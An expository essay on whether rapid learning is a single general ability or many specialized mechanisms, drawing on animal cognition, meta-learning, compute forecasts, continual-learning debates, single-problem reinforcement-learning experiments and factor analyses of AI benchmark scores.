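In *The Principle of Adaptive Specialization as It Applies to Learning and Memory*, Gallistel explains why he expects this variety. Learning extracts useful facts about the world from experience, while memory carries information forward in time. Different facts require different calculations. An ant can work out where its nest is by adding up its steps, but a bee can't use that calculation to predict where the sun will be at nine o'clock. The facts needn't be stored in different ways, so an animal with many learning mechanisms could still have one kind of memory.

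These animals learn from very little experience. The ant, for example, needs only one trip. But each animal learns this efficiently only on one problem, which its ancestors faced long ago. Sutskever already accepts that evolution may have prepared people for vision and movement, so Gallistel's cases don't contradict him. They do show that an animal can learn one thing fast without a general ability to learn fast, so fast learning in one domain is weak evidence of fast learning in another.

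In *Duplications and domain-generality*, Endress draws on research into language learning, sequence learning and mental control to reject both extremes for humans. The brain may contain many copies of similar mechanisms, each working on its own material. Genes often evolve this way, when one is duplicated and the copy takes on a new function.

Several copies of one learning mechanism would explain much of the evidence about people, because damage to one copy would spare the others and practice with one wouldn't improve the rest. But an engineer who worked out the design once could build all of them, so AI might be missing only one component even if people have several mechanisms.

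### Many small gaps

Newman suspects that "sample efficiency" covers many capabilities. Greenblatt sees only differences of degree and doubts that there is a separate capability to find. He thinks it would be hard to name a task on which AI has not been improving.

Byrnes says that people who expect language models to become AGI tend to imagine teaching a model to run a restaurant through a development project, in which somebody collects the emails and files of successful owners, or builds a simulated restaurant, and trains the model on the result. No human owner learns that way, and the data may not exist. Defenders of the project reply that people would benefit from such training too, if they could pass it on to thousands of copies of themselves. They also expect smarter models to learn to run a restaurant without it.

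Since 2025, models have caught up with people on the grid puzzles and then on the games without instructions, and they have only recently begun to improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers. This sequence fits Newman's view, but a single ability could also produce it. If that ability rose steadily from 0 to 10, and the three tasks required levels of 4, 7 and 9, models would master them one after another.

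A reversal, where one model learned puzzles faster than another but games more slowly, would be more informative, because no single scale of learning ability could explain both results. The two models would need similar practice at each task, because otherwise the reversal might only reflect what their developers had chosen to train them on.

### Learning how to learn

A middle position is that efficient learning is general in some ways but is itself a product of earlier learning. Researchers call this *meta-learning*. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues propose it as a way to model the human mind in *Meta-learned models of cognition* (2024). A network is trained on many related tasks and learns its assumptions from them, rather than having a researcher write them by hand.

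A simple example uses bent coins. In each round, a network sees a few tosses of a new coin and predicts the next one. Its weights change only slowly, over thousands of coins. If heads and tails are equally common overall, the best prediction after *h* heads in *n* tosses can take this form:

chance of heads = (*h* + *a*) / (*n* + 2*a*)

The number *a* depends on which coins the network has practised with. It is large if nearly all of them were close to fair, and close to zero if nearly all of them almost always landed the same way up. Slow learning sets *a*. The network then learns about each new coin just by counting heads.

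| Coins the network practised with | *a* | Predicted chance of heads after one head | After three heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all close to fair | 50 | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Every degree of bend equally common | 1 | 67% | 80% |
| Nearly all land the same way every time | Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The same network learns from one toss in the last row but barely reacts to three in the first. Harlow's monkeys, who eventually needed only one try with each new pair of objects, were like the network in the last row. A learned way of learning is efficient only on tasks that resemble the practice. Given a fair coin, for example, the network in the last row would be almost certain of heads after one toss that landed heads.

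Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's 2023 experiments gave evidence for both sides. They trained a small network on a long series of tiny artificial languages, each with different word meanings. It could then work out a new language from 14 examples about as well as people could. But networks trained this way failed on sequences longer than any they had practised.

On this account, people's fast learning could be one mechanism at the bottom, a slow and general one, and many at the top.

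### How much practice would that take?

In a 2020 forecasting report, Ajeya Cotra argued that powerful AI would probably need meta-learning. The standard training procedure makes the same kind of small adjustment for every piece of data, whereas a person can reason about what a particular experience means. She thought researchers were unlikely to design by hand a learning rule as efficient as human learning, so a model would have to learn one.

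She expected this to be expensive, because each practice example is a whole episode of learning. A model learning how to pick up video games, for instance, might need an hour of play per example. She estimated that a model with *N* weights needs about 1,700 × *N*^0.8 examples. For a model with 3 billion weights, which she placed between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, that is about 65 billion examples. At an hour each, they would take more than 7 million years of play. At 10¹¹ calculations per second of play, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which she estimated would cost about $200 million.

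Models have since learned to play unfamiliar games without any known programme of that kind. Her estimate leaves out knowledge that carries over from other training, and language models have a great deal of it. The estimate may still be a fair guide for a network that starts with no prior training.

An essay comparing brains with birds questions the reasoning behind such forecasts. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would work. Early aeroplanes had no feathers and didn't flap, and they became possible once engines were powerful enough for their weight. So even if the human brain has several ways of learning quickly, a machine might not need most of them.

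In the discussion of that essay, one reader suggested that the brain might run something quite like ordinary network training at the lowest level, and that its highly efficient learning could be a skill acquired through that training. Large artificial networks might then acquire it too. The two sides agreed that the answer depends on whether a network as large as a brain, with as many chances to transfer what it had learned, would need as little data as a person.

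Byrnes thinks that searching automatically for a good learning algorithm would take far too much computation. He says that even ambitious searches cover only possibilities that can be specified in about 100 bits, enough for a dozen characters of text. A full learning algorithm takes far more. Learned learning avoids this problem only if ordinary training can build such an algorithm inside a network, and Byrnes doubts that a network with frozen weights can hold one on the scale he has in mind.

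In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer argues that the usual evidence from AI is biased towards the view that a mind can start empty. Developers normally start a network with random weights and train it on huge amounts of data, so its success doesn't show how it would have done with inherited knowledge. Grimmer proposes an evolution-like process that also shapes a network before it starts to learn. Researchers could then see whether evolution favours inherited knowledge or a general learner.

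### Better learning or longer learning?

A model might keep learning as people do if its weights could still change after release. In an online debate about how soon AGI will arrive, one side held that frozen weights and the lack of long-term memory explain nearly everything that models do worse than people. They cited the writer Gwern Branwen's observation that a person who fails at a step early in a long task often succeeds later and soon gets it right almost every time, while a model that hasn't solved a task after a while tends never to solve it.

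Critics replied that this shows a need for better learning rather than longer learning, because people improve during the task by generalising from a few failures. More training data had brought only modest progress on this problem, they argued, and continuing to update the weights would just add more data. The coding model Composer, for example, keeps updating but needs billions of tokens for each update.

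We have to look at the success rate per attempt to see the kind of improvement Branwen describes. A system that learns nothing and succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 attempts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), but its chance on the next attempt is still 2 per cent. Someone who has learned from those attempts will do better on the next one.

One critic also thought that a model may gain less than a person would from being able to remember yesterday's work or test its ideas. A person already has the other abilities needed to use the memory or the test results, and a model may lack them. In the critic's view, people who expect a single fix miss this difference because they imagine themselves in the machine's place.

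The other side's best evidence was that developers had never seriously tried to make language models learn from little data. In the BabyLM competition, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by early adolescence. Some of these models roughly matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a very small budget. The critic said that matching GPT-4 with only ten times the text a well-read person reads in 50 years would be a real surprise, but would matter less than a model inventing interesting new concepts.

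A fairly simple experiment could distinguish the two views. A researcher would let a model keep updating its weights through a hundred unfamiliar tasks and count the examples it needs to learn each one. If the count falls steadily, continued training also helps the model learn faster. If the model keeps all its old skills but needs as many examples for the last task as for the first, continued training has only helped it remember.

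### From gaps in machines to gaps in people

In July 2026 the best public models gained almost nothing from 30 playthroughs of the card game Earthborne Rangers. Within weeks, OpenAI's models were solving famous open problems in mathematics. If a machine can solve hard maths problems without being able to learn a game through repeated play, the two abilities may be separate in people too.

Models could do well at mathematics and badly at the game even if people use the same skill for both, because a machine may reach the same result by another route. A pocket calculator multiplies perfectly and can't read, but that isn't evidence about whether people use language when they multiply. The models' success in mathematics may likewise come more from practice than from fast learning, and they have had far less practice at the game.

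We could check this by removing the advantage of practice. A researcher would invent a branch of mathematics with unfamiliar rules, teach a model both this and an unfamiliar game, and measure how much it improves at each.

| Invented mathematics | Unfamiliar game | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Learns slowly | Learns slowly | The earlier success in mathematics came mostly from practice |
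| Learns quickly | Learns slowly | The machine has a way of learning mathematics that doesn't work on games |
| Learns quickly | Learns quickly | One way of learning could be enough for both |

Only the middle result would be a dissociation between two kinds of learning, and the invented mathematics would have to be unlike anything in the training data. That is hard to guarantee for a model trained on most of what mathematicians have written. The result would make separate mechanisms in people more plausible, but researchers would still have to test people. If people have separate mechanisms, some brain injuries should impair only one kind of learning and other injuries only the other, a pattern called a double dissociation. If they have a shared mechanism, damage to it should slow both kinds.

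The gap has also narrowed, now that the newest models improve with practice at the game. Developers change many things between versions and publish little about them, so it is unclear whether any single change raised both abilities. If one did, that would be good evidence for a shared component in machines.

### Training on a single problem

Transfer within a model is easier to study because researchers can control what it practises. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on a single problem, then tested it on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and other subjects.

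One of their problems starts with a 100-sided polygon whose corners have *x*-coordinates that add up to 2,009. The midpoints of its sides are the corners of a second polygon, and the midpoints of the second polygon's sides are the corners of a third. The model has to find the sum of the *x*-coordinates of the third polygon's corners. The sum is still 2,009, because each corner contributes half its *x*-coordinate to each of the two midpoints next to it.

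| What the model received | Average score across subjects |
|---|---|
| No examples or further training | 6.4% |
| One problem shown in the input, weights unchanged | 7.7 to 19.4% |
| Training on more than 1,000 maths problems | 19.5 to 25.0% |
| Training on one existing maths problem | 23.8 to 29.2% |
| Training on one problem written to combine several sciences | 30.8% |

Training a model on a single maths problem can improve its scores more than training it on a thousand. In the half of subjects least like mathematics, scores were 14.5 points higher with the best single problems than with the full set of problems. In the other half, they were 7.7 points higher. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may strengthen reasoning in general.

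Training on one problem, however, involved 286,720 attempts, because each of the 140 training steps used 128 copies of the problem and 16 answers to each copy. People would not call a student who made that many attempts at one problem a fast learner.

The model probably also had most of the ability already. Before training, it scored 5.1 per cent in biology, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing on a multiple-choice test with ten options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Just showing it one algebra problem raised that score to 38.7 per cent, even though algebra contains no biology. Training on a geometry problem raised the biology score to 55.1 per cent but lowered the mathematics score from 20.4 to 15.5 per cent.

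The most successful problem seems to have had the wrong answer. The problem is to work out how many photons of violet light it takes to break 30 chemical bonds in a piece of DNA. The bonds take 600 kilojoules per mole and two photons supply about 598.5, so the correct answer is three, but the training rewarded two. Someone learning physics from this problem should have become worse at it.

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately by training a related Qwen model with random rewards. Its score on a standard maths test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing. So reinforcement learning can bring out abilities that a model uses across subjects, such as working through a question and stating an answer clearly. This is real transfer, but it is poor evidence of a shared way of *acquiring* new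 abilities.

### A general factor in machines

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a mental test. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a general factor accounted for much of this pattern. Larger models scored higher on that factor.

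An earlier analysis, by Ryan Burnell, Andrew Conway and colleagues in 2023, examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Conway is also one of the psychologists who explained the human general factor as the result of overlapping processes. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found one large dimension of general capability and a smaller one that separated models good at long, independent tasks from models good at mathematics and vision. Epoch called the smaller one "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it. A single scale can't explain why one model is better at long tasks while another is better at mathematics and vision.

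One explanation for a general factor in AI models doesn't apply to people. Companies with more money train larger models on more data of every kind, so their models improve at everything together. Similarly, rich hospitals tend to have both good heart surgeons and good eye surgeons, though neither skill produces the other. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 across models, and each correlates at 0.85 with the computing power used in training, then their correlation among models trained with equal computing power would be (0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²), or only about 0.28.

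These analyses also use scores, which measure what a model can already do. To answer Newman's question about how quickly a model learns, researchers would need to analyse learning gains across many models and kinds of task. Continual Learning Bench has the right kind of data, but for only 12 systems, several of which run the same model. Even if all 12 were unrelated, a correlation between two domains would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.
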